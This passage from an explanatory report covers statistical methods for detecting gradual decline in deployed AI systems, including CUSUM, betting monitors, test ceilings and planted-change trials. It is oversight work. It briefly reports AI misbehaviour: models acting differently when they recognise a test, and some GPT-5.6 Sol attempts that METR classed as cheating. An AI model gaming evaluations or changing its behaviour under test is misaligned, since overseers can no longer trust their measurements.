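| 4 | 93.7 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 94.6 | 0.4 | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 2.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 93.4 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 3.12 |
| 8 | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.43 | 4.55 |
| 9 | 92.9 | 2.1 | 1.53 | 6.08 |

The rule raises the alarm in week 9. No single fall reached the 2.2 points that the ordinary 5% test requires, so that test would not have detected the decline. The total was last at zero in week 3, which gives a rough date for the onset.

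CUSUM is sensitive to an inaccurate baseline because it adds the same error to its running total every week. With these settings, an unchanged assistant would set off a false alarm about once in 1,300 weeks. If the operator had set the baseline 0.3 points too high, it would set one off about once in 150 weeks. Autocorrelated errors cause extra false alarms with CUSUM too.

### How long the rule takes

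In 1971, Gary Lorden showed how the delay depends on the false alarm interval. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain the result. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay, for the least favourable start date and earlier readings, is roughly

ln γ / (information per reading)

The information per reading measures how strongly a typical reading after the change favours "changed" over "unchanged". For a step of δ standard deviations in normally distributed readings, it is δ²/2. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the minimum possible detection delay as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides later proved that no rule does better on Lorden's worst-case measure of delay for a step of known size.

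With γ = 200 readings between false alarms, a step of one σ takes about 11 readings to detect and a step of half a σ about 42. Halving the step quadruples the delay. Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. Multiplying γ by ten adds about five readings for a one-σ step.

These delays are longer than necessary for an operator who wants one false alarm every 200 readings. A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms, but the true average can be several times longer, as in the example above. The operator can simulate an unchanged system and lower the threshold until false alarms come every 200 readings on average. The table compares the average delays, in readings, with each CUSUM designed for the step it is detecting.

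| Rule | Step of one σ | Step of half a σ |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 17 | 53 |
| Lorden's formula | 11 | 42 |
| CUSUM with the lowered threshold | 7 | 19 |

Veeravalli and Banerjee found a similar gap for a related rule. When they allowed a 12% chance of a false alarm, the simulated delay for a one-σ step was 6.9 readings, while their formula gave 10.3. The formula's relative error shrank as false alarms became rarer.

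The operator doesn't need to know the size of the change precisely. A CUSUM designed for a one-σ step takes about 22 readings to detect a half-σ step, only three more than a CUSUM designed for a half-σ step.

### Other ways to combine the readings

CUSUM in effect considers every possible start date and keeps the one with the strongest evidence. Several related rules use the same readings differently.

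Albert Shiryaev's rule calculates the probability that the change has already happened and raises the alarm when that probability is high enough. The operator has to assume how likely a change is to begin in any given week. If that assumption is right, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same chance of a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate the rule with a step of 0.1σ at reading 500. The change isn't visible in a plot of the data, but the rule detected it at about reading 1,000.

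The assumption about onset matters most when the readings contain little information, as they do early in a slow decline. If the operator assumes a 1% chance of onset each week and the readings are completely uninformative, the calculated probability that the decline has begun still passes 95% after 298 weeks, so an alarm set at 95% would go off only because time had passed.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule needs no such assumption. It adds up the evidence for all possible start dates instead of keeping only the strongest. If *L* is how many times more likely the latest reading is after the change than before it, the new total is

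*R* = (1 + previous *R*) × *L*

Raising an alarm when *R* reaches γ guarantees a false alarm interval of at least γ readings. This guarantee is less conservative than CUSUM's, so setting the threshold from it adds less unnecessary delay. For a one-σ step and γ = 200, the true interval with *R* is about 360 readings.

A moving-average rule compares the mean of the latest readings with the baseline. An exponentially weighted version gives each reading a little less weight than the one after it. Both are easy to explain to a committee, but the operator has to decide how much of the past to include.

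If the size of the change is unknown, a likelihood-ratio rule can estimate it. For every possible start date, the operator calculates the average fall since then, multiplies it by the square root of the number of readings since then, and divides by σ. The alarm depends on the largest result. As false alarms become very rare, this rule's delay approaches that of a rule designed for the true size. However, the operator has to keep the old readings, because a running total is no longer enough. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that a simple rule designed for the hardest plausible change can be faster when false alarms are only moderately rare.

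### From a step to a ramp

On a ramp, each reading contains more information than the one before. If the score falls by *c* standard deviations per reading, the reading *i* weeks after onset contributes *c*²*i*²/2. Over *T* weeks this adds up to about *c*²*T*³/6. Setting that sum equal to ln γ gives

*T* ≈ ∛(6 ln γ / *c*²)

For a decline of 0.1 points a week, *c* is 0.1/1.14, or 0.088. With γ = 200 weeks, the detection delay is about 16 weeks. A decline of 0.5 points a week takes about 5.5 weeks to detect.

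Raising the interval between false alarms from 200 weeks to 10,000 would lengthen the longer delay only from 16 weeks to 19. An operator whose staff have begun to ignore alarms can therefore make false alarms much rarer with little added delay.

The ordinary fitted line took 23 weeks to detect the same decline. The ramp rule is faster partly because it uses a known slope and baseline, while the fitted line has to estimate both. The two figures also measure different things, since 23 weeks gives an 80% chance of detection in one 5% test, while 16 weeks is the average delay for a rule that the operator applies every week. With a known baseline and start date, the fitted line took 14.5 weeks, so by these measures, not knowing the start date adds about a week and a half.

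The ramp formula agrees with a more general result. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) studies changes that keep developing after they begin. It proves that, as false alarms become rarer, the shortest possible average delay approaches the time at which the accumulated information reaches ln γ, and that a form of CUSUM achieves this delay. The paper's worked examples are changes that grow exponentially or fade away, but a steady ramp also meets the theorem's conditions. Adding up the information week by week instead of using the approximation gives 15.5 weeks.

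This is again a limit for very rare false alarms, so 16 weeks is only a guide at γ = 200. The error matters less than it did for steps, because the delay grows with the cube root of the information the rule needs. If the rule needed half as much information, the delay would fall by a fifth, to about 13 weeks.

The theorem also covers the accelerating decline from the previous section, in which a loss of 0.01 points doubled every ten weeks. A rule designed for this pattern would take about 71 weeks to detect the decline, only slightly less than the 75 weeks the fitted line takes. Almost all the information arrives at the end, so even the best rule leaves the operator just 29 weeks before the loss reaches ten points.

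A change that fades can be even harder to detect. If users learn to work around a fault, for example, later readings may contain less and less information. Liang and colleagues' guarantee fails if the information per reading shrinks as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of readings since onset.

The ramp version of CUSUM can't use a simple running total, because a new reading can make an earlier start date more plausible than the previous best. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the best start date moves from the second reading back to the first when the third arrives. A weekly monitor has so few readings that it is easy to recalculate from scratch each time.

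They also applied a version that estimates the shape of the change to Covid-19 cases in three American counties, starting in June 2021. The statistic stayed near zero until about late July, then rose almost vertically past the threshold. This shows the method can work on a gradual change in real data, but nobody knows exactly when the new wave began, so the detection delay can't be measured from this example.

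### Choosing how far back to look

The number of recent readings a monitor uses is its *window*. In Liang and colleagues' theory, the window must be at least as long as the expected delay. By the ramp formula, that minimum is 16 weeks for a decline of 0.1 points a week and about 75 weeks for a decline of 0.01 points a week.

The table shows the effect for moving averages that the operator compares with a fixed baseline. The alarm goes off when an average falls below the baseline by three times its own standard error. Each entry is the number of weeks until the expected fall in the average reaches that threshold.

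| Change | 4-week window | 16-week window | 52-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall of 3 points | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Decline of 0.1 points a week | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| Decline of 0.01 points a week | 173 | 93 | 73 |

The long window dilutes a sudden change with months of normal readings. The short one is too noisy to show a small loss, so a slow decline must continue for years before it stands out.

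A short window is even worse if the operator compares it with the window just before it. If the score falls 0.1 points a week, the averages of two successive four-week windows differ by only 0.4 points, about half the standard error of that difference. The gap stays at 0.4 points however long the decline lasts.

An adaptive baseline has the same defect. If a monitor moves its baseline a fifth of the way towards each new reading, then during a decline of 0.1 points a week the baseline follows the score down and settles half a point above it. That gap is less than the 0.57-point allowance in the CUSUM example, so the CUSUM total tends to return to zero and any alarm is mostly due to chance. An operator who needs an adaptive baseline for another purpose, such as following seasonal changes in demand, should also keep a fixed one.

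It makes sense to run several windows of different lengths at once when the speed of the change is uncertain. The speed is often uncertain for a hosted model, because a provider's update can cause a sudden change and an agent's growing memory can cause a slow decline. The shortest window should suit the fastest plausible change, and the longest should suit the slowest change that could become intolerable before the next full reassessment. One window is enough if the operator knows roughly how fast the change would be.

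Running several windows increases the number of false alarms, but correcting for this adds little delay. If three rules each have a false alarm interval of 600 weeks, together they raise a false alarm no more than about once every 200 weeks. By the ramp formula, lengthening a rule's interval from 200 to 600 weeks delays detection of a decline of 0.1 points a week by only one week.

### Modelling a gradual onset

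A Bayesian model can treat a gradual change as a state with its own beginning, speed and end. Browne built one that tracks thousands of possible histories of the system. In each history, the monitored quantity is either stable or changing at some rate. After every reading, the model keeps more copies of the histories that predicted it well. It raises an alarm when the odds that a new phase has begun pass a threshold, such as 19 to 1.

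Browne tested the model on artificial readings that were stable for 25 readings, fell by 0.04σ per reading for the next 100, and then stayed at the new level. Over 30 trials, the model detected the start of the decline after an average of 22 readings, compared with 53 to 65 for two methods that assumed a step change. It produced one false alarm at the 19-to-1 threshold. It also detected the end of the decline after about 30 readings, which the other methods never did.

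The comparison exaggerates the benefit of modelling a ramp. One of the step methods was given the final level and tested for a sudden 4σ drop to it. Readings from a gradual decline are closer to that level than to the old one only after the halfway point, 50 readings after onset. The other method had to estimate the new level from data that included the early part of the decline. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline, designed for a 1σ step, would probably have detected the onset in 25 to 30 readings. A rule designed for the full eventual loss is a poor choice when the operator needs to catch the change early.

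Browne's model also received favourable information, including the starting level, the noise and the rate of decline to within about 10%. Wider limits on the rate led to longer delays. The model's main advantage for an overseer may be that it estimates how fast the system is changing, which an operator needs to know after an alarm to work out how much time is left. In the test, this estimate was most reliable around the moments of detection, but its typical error was still about 40% of the true rate.

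### Monitoring by betting

The rules so far assume that the operator knows how readings normally vary and which score to watch. *Anytime-valid* methods relax these assumptions while still limiting false alarms. Xie considers them a natural fit for language models, because people query the models repeatedly and use earlier answers to decide what to do next.

Anytime-valid tests work like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the assistant's readings will be worse than the baseline. If nothing has changed, no strategy can make the dollar grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

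This guarantee is valuable when the possible start date is known, for example after an announced update. But if the change begins a year later, the gambler may already have lost almost all of the stake. An *e-detector* solves this by staking a new dollar each week. In the Shiryaev–Roberts version, the operator adds up the current value of all the stakes and raises the alarm when the total reaches $200. Since the gambler receives one dollar a week and can't expect a profit from an unchanged system, false alarms come at least 200 weeks apart on average. This limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance that one ever occurs.

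The gambler may change strategy at any time based on past readings. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to monitor text and images without deciding in advance what to look for. Their program estimates when a change may have begun, learns how the data before and after that date differ, and bets that the next item will resemble the later data. It uses a separate sample of normal data to set fair odds. Strictly, the guarantee holds only as that sample becomes very large, but 30 items were enough to control false alarms in their experiments.

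In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose abruptly from 52% to 88%. One monitor used a language model to propose possible changes and soon identified the right one. The only faster monitor was given the true difference between the two sets of reviews, and it was only slightly faster. Another monitor searched for text resembling a few sample phrases about ambiance, but it was slow because the samples represented the topic poorly.

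The researchers also tested the monitors on notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the doctors' edits. All the adaptive monitors detected a known model update faster than the fixed ones. After the update, doctors restructured the notes or removed unnecessary material less often, and many said the notes had improved. An improvement can therefore set off such a monitor, just as it can set off the update checks.

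The flexibility can lengthen the delay, because the monitor makes poor bets while it is still learning. Simply sizing the bet for a step of half a σ when the step is really one σ raises the expected delay from about 11 readings to 14. Zhou and colleagues note that betting methods with a fixed target are generally more conservative than an established alternative. The adaptive versions were faster in their experiments because they could find changes that the fixed monitors represented badly.

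All of these experiments used abrupt changes, so the delay in detecting a slow decline is untested and may be long. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the shape of the change, but it assumes that normal readings are independent and follow one stable pattern.

CUSUM is simpler and should usually be faster for the Monday test, where the operator has fixed questions and a precise baseline. Betting is more useful for the assistant's live conversations, where the operator can't list every possible change beforehand.

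## Changes that the tests do not register

An alarm rule can detect only changes that affect its readings. If the travel assistant gets worse in a way that doesn't affect Monday's score, CUSUM, the fitted line and the betting monitor will raise alarms only as often as they would if the assistant hadn't changed.

A test score can stay level while a system changes, for several reasons. The questions may be so hard that the system keeps failing them as it improves, or so easy that it already passes them all. The test may leave out the trait that is changing. The system may also run under different settings in the test than in use. Taking more readings does not solve any of these problems, because each reading has the same flaw.

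### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test has a *floor effect* when it is so hard that it can't distinguish a weak system from a slightly better one, and a *ceiling effect* when it is so easy that it can't distinguish a strong system from a stronger one.

Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps. An AI system has the same chance of completing each step, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The table compares two ways of scoring 20 attempts.

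| Chance of completing each step | Chance of a complete attack | Chance that all 20 attempts fail | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 98% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 56% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | Under 0.1% | 5.9 |

In the example from Gekker and colleagues, the danger threshold was a 10% chance of success, which this system reaches when it completes about 80% of the steps. At 70%, a developer that counted only complete attacks would still be more likely than not to see a score of zero, even though the average number of completed steps would already have more than doubled.

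Ceiling effects hide later progress, and they can also hide the start of a decline. If Monday's questions were so easy that a much worse assistant could answer them, the score would stay near 100% while customers with harder requests got bad advice.

A test of suitable average difficulty still contains many tasks that reveal little about small changes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, puts GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A slightly better or worse model would probably differ mainly on the tasks with mixed results, so rerunning the others would add little.

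### Traits and settings the test leaves out

None of OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o measured flattery, so good scores on those tests could not rule it out. Similarly, if none of the travel operator's Monday questions involve baggage fees, the assistant could stop disclosing them altogether without lowering its score.

Adding the missing questions later solves only part of the problem, because a new test has no baseline. Suppose the operator adds fee questions in week 30 and the assistant answers 88% of them correctly. That could be a steep decline or the assistant's normal level. If the original version is still available, the operator can find out by running it on the same questions. Otherwise, any decline may have begun at any time since launch.

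A test that covers the right trait can still miss a change because of its settings. In Kaplan's experiment, a 30-point fall did not show when reasoning was switched on. Tests can also make a system look weaker than it is by giving it poor tools or too few tokens, so METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget.

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. If so, the benchmark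 trend can't by itself show how performance in real use is changing.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The highest danger found is a lower bound

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how gaps in testing delay detection. It places dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and records the highest level that any test finds. That level is a lower bound, because the system may be capable of more.

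Let *y* be the system's true level and *ŷ* any lower level. The chance that the tests have found nothing above *ŷ* is

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫*r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*

Here *r*(*u*) is the *sensitivity* of the tests at level *u*, which works like a rate of detection. If the sensitivity is 2 across one whole level, the chance that the tests find nothing there is e⁻², or 14%. If it is 0.5, the chance is 61%.

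The chance of having detected that a system has crossed a danger threshold is 1 − *F*, with the integral starting at the threshold. Tests below the threshold don't contribute, because finding a lesser capability does not show that the system has crossed the threshold.

In the paper's example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the system's true level rises by one at each step. Bova and colleagues compare a more sensitive set of tests with a less sensitive one. They show the sensitivities only in a chart, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. On average, the more sensitive tests detect that the system has crossed the threshold 0.5 steps late, and the less sensitive ones 1.5 steps late. If a step were a four-month doubling of the time horizon, those lags would be two months and six months.

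They then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. The table gives the results for all four cases. The last column includes crossings that the tests never detect, which count as infinitely late.

| Sensitivity above the threshold | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Mean lag, if detected | Median lag, all crossings |
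|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 steps | 0.3 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps | 1.4 steps |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps | 0.3 steps |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | About 40% | 1.3 steps | 2.9 steps |

With the less sensitive tests, the mean lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.3 because the average leaves out crossings that the tests don't detect. The median lag over all crossings, including the undetected ones, doubles. The record of past cases similarly leaves out changes that nobody noticed.

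Concentrating the tests at the dangerous end causes a different problem. Bova and colleagues reverse the sensitivities, so the tests register little below level 6 and much more above it. By their formula, a system at the threshold of 5 would then appear, on average, to be at about level 1. The tests usually detect the crossing about one step later than before, and overseers see almost no trend beforehand.

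Competition can create such gaps over time. In another simulation, a developer invests heavily in tests, then cuts back under commercial pressure. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, but it falls far behind once the systems outgrow them, just past the danger threshold. Several years of accurate results are therefore weak evidence that the next result will be accurate.

### What the model assumes

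The model's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues consider some of its assumptions unlikely to hold in practice. For example, the model treats danger as one-dimensional, but they note that the greatest risks come from combinations of capabilities. A system with moderate skill at both planning and deception could be more dangerous than its score on either would suggest.

The model also assumes that there are no false positives. Because the estimate is the highest level found, a single false positive can set it too high. If 100 tests each had a 1% chance of a false positive, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. More tests always help in the model, but a real developer would also have to use part of the time budget to check surprising results before acting on them.

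A less obvious assumption is that tests at different levels fail independently. A faulty set-up that makes a system fail one test may make it fail others too. Adding tests would then reduce the chance of missing a crossing much more slowly than the formula suggests.

Nobody can yet put reliable real-world numbers into the formula. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer sensitivities from published evaluations by two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research. The model's practical use is to show which gaps would do the most damage.

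### When the budget removes the hardest tasks

Hard tests are often cut first because they cost the most. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimated from METR's data that the cost of running an AI system on a task roughly doubles when the task would take a person twice as long. If a test has the same number of tasks at each doubling of length, the longest group costs about as much as all the shorter ones together. Halving the budget by cutting the most expensive tasks first would remove that whole group.

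Bova's simulation of the effect on detection predicts a new model's ability every three months from 2025 to 2030. A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When the budget is too small, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. The danger threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is right for continuous work, but it is about seven weeks at 40 hours a week.

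The simulation compares two ways of turning the results into an alarm. One is a weighted score that gives more credit for harder tasks. The other is the *logistic estimator*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It fits an S-shaped curve to success rates at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With smaller budgets, the weighted score detected the crossing later and was more likely to miss it entirely. The logistic estimator showed no such lag. For example, suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, and full success at level n earns n points. The maximum score is 55. Without the three hardest levels it is only 28, so an alarm set at 30 could never go off. The logistic estimator can still use the remaining levels to estimate where the curve crosses 50%.

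An evaluator could also lower the alarm level to match the smaller test. To do so, the evaluator would need to know how a dangerous system would score on the remaining tasks, and the logistic curve provides this information.

The simulation favours the logistic estimator because it generates the results from a logistic curve, so the estimator always has the right general shape. Bova also gives all the simulated models the same slope, the average slope in METR's data, although the real slopes varied considerably.

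The slope matters whenever the estimator has to extrapolate beyond the longest tasks in the test. Suppose the longest tasks left take eight hours, and a system succeeds at 80% of them. If its success rate falls from 90% to 10% over six doublings of task length, its horizon is about 30 hours. The horizon is about 15 hours if the same fall takes three doublings, and about 110 hours if it takes twelve. Shorter tasks can help to estimate the slope, but they can't show whether the curve bends after eight hours.

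Some evidence suggests that the shape varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks of two to 30 minutes, but the relation was close to a straight line elsewhere. A test left with only tasks from the flat stretch would give almost no basis for predicting success on longer ones.

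Bova's result should therefore hold despite ordinary differences in slope, as long as the remaining tasks cover much of the curve. It is much less certain when the threshold lies well beyond the hardest task. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that check the fit, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks.

The simulation also uses an outdated assumption that time horizons double about every seven months, while more recent estimates are closer to four. A system starting at one hour would take nearly five years to reach 291 hours at the slower pace and less than three at the faster one. A delay of the same number of months would therefore use up a larger share of the available time at the faster pace.

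### METR's 16-hour ceiling

METR's measurements show how quickly a test can become too easy to measure further improvement. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was both easy enough to register the abilities of GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, the shortest of which take a person only seconds.

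In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete most of it.

The effect was visible in the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. The estimate was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks, and that their human completion times are more often estimated than measured. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR needs harder tasks that a model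 fails as well as easier ones that it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for an upper limit on its horizon.

The next leading model made the problem worse. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. On May 8, 2026, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

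Near a test's ceiling, scoring decisions can affect the result more than the model's ability does. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and classified some of its attempts as cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The gap is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

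METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. The 16-hour notice applied to the previous suite, so it is not a permanent limit on what METR can measure. But the lengths of the longest new tasks are again estimates, so some of the uncertainty that Cotra described remains.

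The new tasks may also be too hard to show early improvement. In one of them, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. If they counted only useful designs, the count could stay at zero for some time while models improved. Grading how close each design came to being useful would show progress earlier.

More than six months passed between the notice and the update. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow about threefold in that time. A developer that starts designing harder tasks only when a model reaches the ceiling of its current test could therefore miss a large change while building them.

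### Counting from the last informative test

The budget inequality allows for a full test interval after the last clean reading from a test that could have shown the change. A clean reading from any other test does not restart the interval.

Suppose a developer's safeguards must be in place before a system can do 40-hour tasks, and the developer needs three months to decide and respond. The developer tests every three months with a suite that is reliable for tasks of up to 16 hours, and the system's time horizon doubles every four months.

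| Month | True horizon | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 3 | 20 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 3.9 | 24 hours | No test, but the response must begin now |
| 6 | 34 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 6.9 | 40 hours | No test |
| 9 | 57 hours | At least 16 hours |

The month 3 result confirms that the system has passed 16 hours, but it sets no upper bound. The developer should therefore count from month 0, when the test last gave an upper bound. If the developer took the month 3 result to mean exactly 16 hours, it would expect the system to reach the limit in month 8.3 and would start its response nearly six weeks too late. Waiting for the month 6 test would be even worse. Later results would stay the same however capable the system became.

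The relevant date is when the evaluator tested the system, not when it published the result. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that publication can come much later. METR also doesn't measure every major model, so a gap on its chart is not evidence that nothing changed.

The same rule applies to behaviour. If the travel operator switches off the assistant's reasoning in week 20 to save money, earlier readings taken with reasoning on no longer count as clean readings of the product. The operator should measure elapsed time from the last test with reasoning off, even if that test was before launch.

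If nobody has tested the relevant trait under the relevant settings, there is no date from which to count the detection delay, and the change could go undetected indefinitely. A customer complaint might reveal it, but the operator can't schedule complaints. Until a suitable test exists, the operator has to rely on limits on how people use the system.

### Choosing tests that cover each other's gaps

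A developer should test both below and above the danger threshold. Tests below it show the trend and give people time to prepare, while tests above it make it less likely that a crossing goes unnoticed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the systems' current level and tests of more severe dangers. If a developer tests only near the current level, the estimate falls further behind over time. Testing only at the threshold keeps the developer from seeing the systems approach it.

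Using measures that fail for different reasons also helps. If two tests each miss a change 40% of the time and their failures are independent, both miss it only 16% of the time. If both fail for the same reason, the chance of missing it remains 40%. Two sets of travel questions with the same settings and the same judge are closer to the second case.

After one capability test reaches its ceiling, another with a different range can still measure progress. In April 2026, a month before the 16-hour notice, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. AI agents completed some tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program. These tasks cover a narrow kind of work, so the results do not establish a general horizon of several weeks, but they did show ability that the main suite could not measure reliably.

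Estimated success rates on OpenAI's internal research tasks are also far enough from 0% and 100% to show a further rise or fall. From March to October 2026, they rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But OpenAI makes these estimates from its own work, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

Besides a model's answers, UK AISI lists its internal activity, written reasoning, actions and messages to other systems as sources of evidence about its behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, readings of internal activity shifted a lot while the score with reasoning on barely changed. But these sources can deteriorate together. Taylor, who co-wrote the institute's report, suggests studying which monitoring methods are likely to fail at the same time. The report also advises developers to keep some sources out of training, so that training a model to look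 good on one measure does not make the others less reliable.

Developers should also write down the assumptions behind each test and when they are likely to stop being true. The institute's report recommends including this forecast in risk assessments, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". For example, if a time-horizon suite is reliable up to 16 hours, and the best system is at four hours and doubling every four months, the system will reach the suite's limit in eight months. If harder tasks take six months to build, work on them has to start within two months.

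## Testing the monitor with planted changes

If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the system may not have changed, or the monitor may be broken. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran five standard detectors on conversations with language models, and one never raised an alarm because its code left out a term in the formula for the cut-off. An overseer can find such faults with a *planted change*, a deliberate change of known size and start date used to test whether and when the monitor detects it.

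### The procedure

The travel operator can test its monitor in five steps:

1. Write down the questions, judge, baseline and alarm rule, and keep them fixed until the trials are over.
2. Run the monitor on unchanged copies of the assistant and count the false alarms.
3. Plant sudden falls and steady declines of several sizes, each on a random date.
4. Record the delay in every trial, including trials with no alarm.
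5. Repeat the trials on another model and with another kind of change, neither of which the operator used to choose the rule.

The trials should use a copy of the assistant that no customer relies on. The operator can take twenty "weekly" readings in an afternoon. To plant a steady decline, it can build a worse version of the assistant and send it a growing share of the test questions. If the worse version scores 45% and the normal one 95%, sending the worse version an extra 1% of the questions each week lowers the expected score by half a point a week. The operator can also plant a change by fine-tuning at known doses, as in Kaplan's experiment. Subtracting points from recorded scores takes less work, but it tests only the alarm rule, not whether a real change would affect the answers to the test questions.

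Planting changes on random dates matters because the detection delay depends partly on how soon the next test comes and how close the CUSUM total already is to its threshold.

The operator should plant changes of several sizes because a monitor can be fast enough for one decline and too slow for another. The table applies the earlier CUSUM rule to declines that begin just after a test. As before, the operator can accept a loss of six points and needs three weeks to decide and respond. The last column ignores noise.

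| Planted decline | Budget | Weeks until the expected CUSUM total passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a week | 57 weeks | 17 |
| 0.5 points a week | 9 weeks | 6 |
| 1 point a week | 3 weeks | 4 |

The rule should therefore pass at the two slower speeds and usually fail at the fastest. The trials would show whether the real monitor behaves as calculated.

To show with 95% confidence that false alarms average at least 200 weeks apart, the operator needs about 600 weekly readings without an alarm, because a monitor that averaged exactly 200 weeks between false alarms would produce 600 such readings in a row only 5% of the time. Readings from a single afternoon miss slow variation, such as the weekly pattern that Tschisgale and Wulff found, so the operator should also check the frozen rule against the real Monday record.

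Developers have to measure a monitor's false alarms and detection delays with the same settings. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate detectors with one-off tests on artificial shifts, whereas a monitor in use tests repeatedly. In its simulations of 30 days of monitoring, a standard correction for repeated testing greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. A developer who reported false alarms with the correction and delays without it would be combining results from two different monitors.

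The operator should also compare each delay with the budget, as well as with other monitors' delays. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the data for a question-answering model drifted until the model's true risk passed the allowed limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the older one at about step 530. Even the faster alarm came about 220 steps after the risk passed the limit. Both methods wait for strong evidence that the risk is above the limit, so an overseer who needs to act before the risk becomes intolerable would have to set the limit well below that level.

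### Trials that end without an alarm

The mean delay is misleading when a monitor misses some changes, as in Bova and colleagues' simulation. Suppose the operator compares two monitors in 20 trials each, with a budget of nine weeks. Monitor A detects 12 changes after five weeks and misses the other eight. Monitor B detects all 20 after eight weeks.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay of the changes found | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
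| Median delay, all trials | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Mean delay if trials stop after 26 weeks | 13.4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Mean delay if trials stop after 52 weeks | 23.8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Share found within nine weeks | 60% | 100% |

Monitor A looks better on the first two measures, although it misses 40% of the changes. Zhou and colleagues report a mean that includes the misses, counting each trial up to the alarm or the end of the data. This is fairer than excluding them, but the result depends on how long the trials last. The share of changes found within the budget doesn't depend on trial length in this way. The operator should still publish all the delays, because someone with a different budget will need them.

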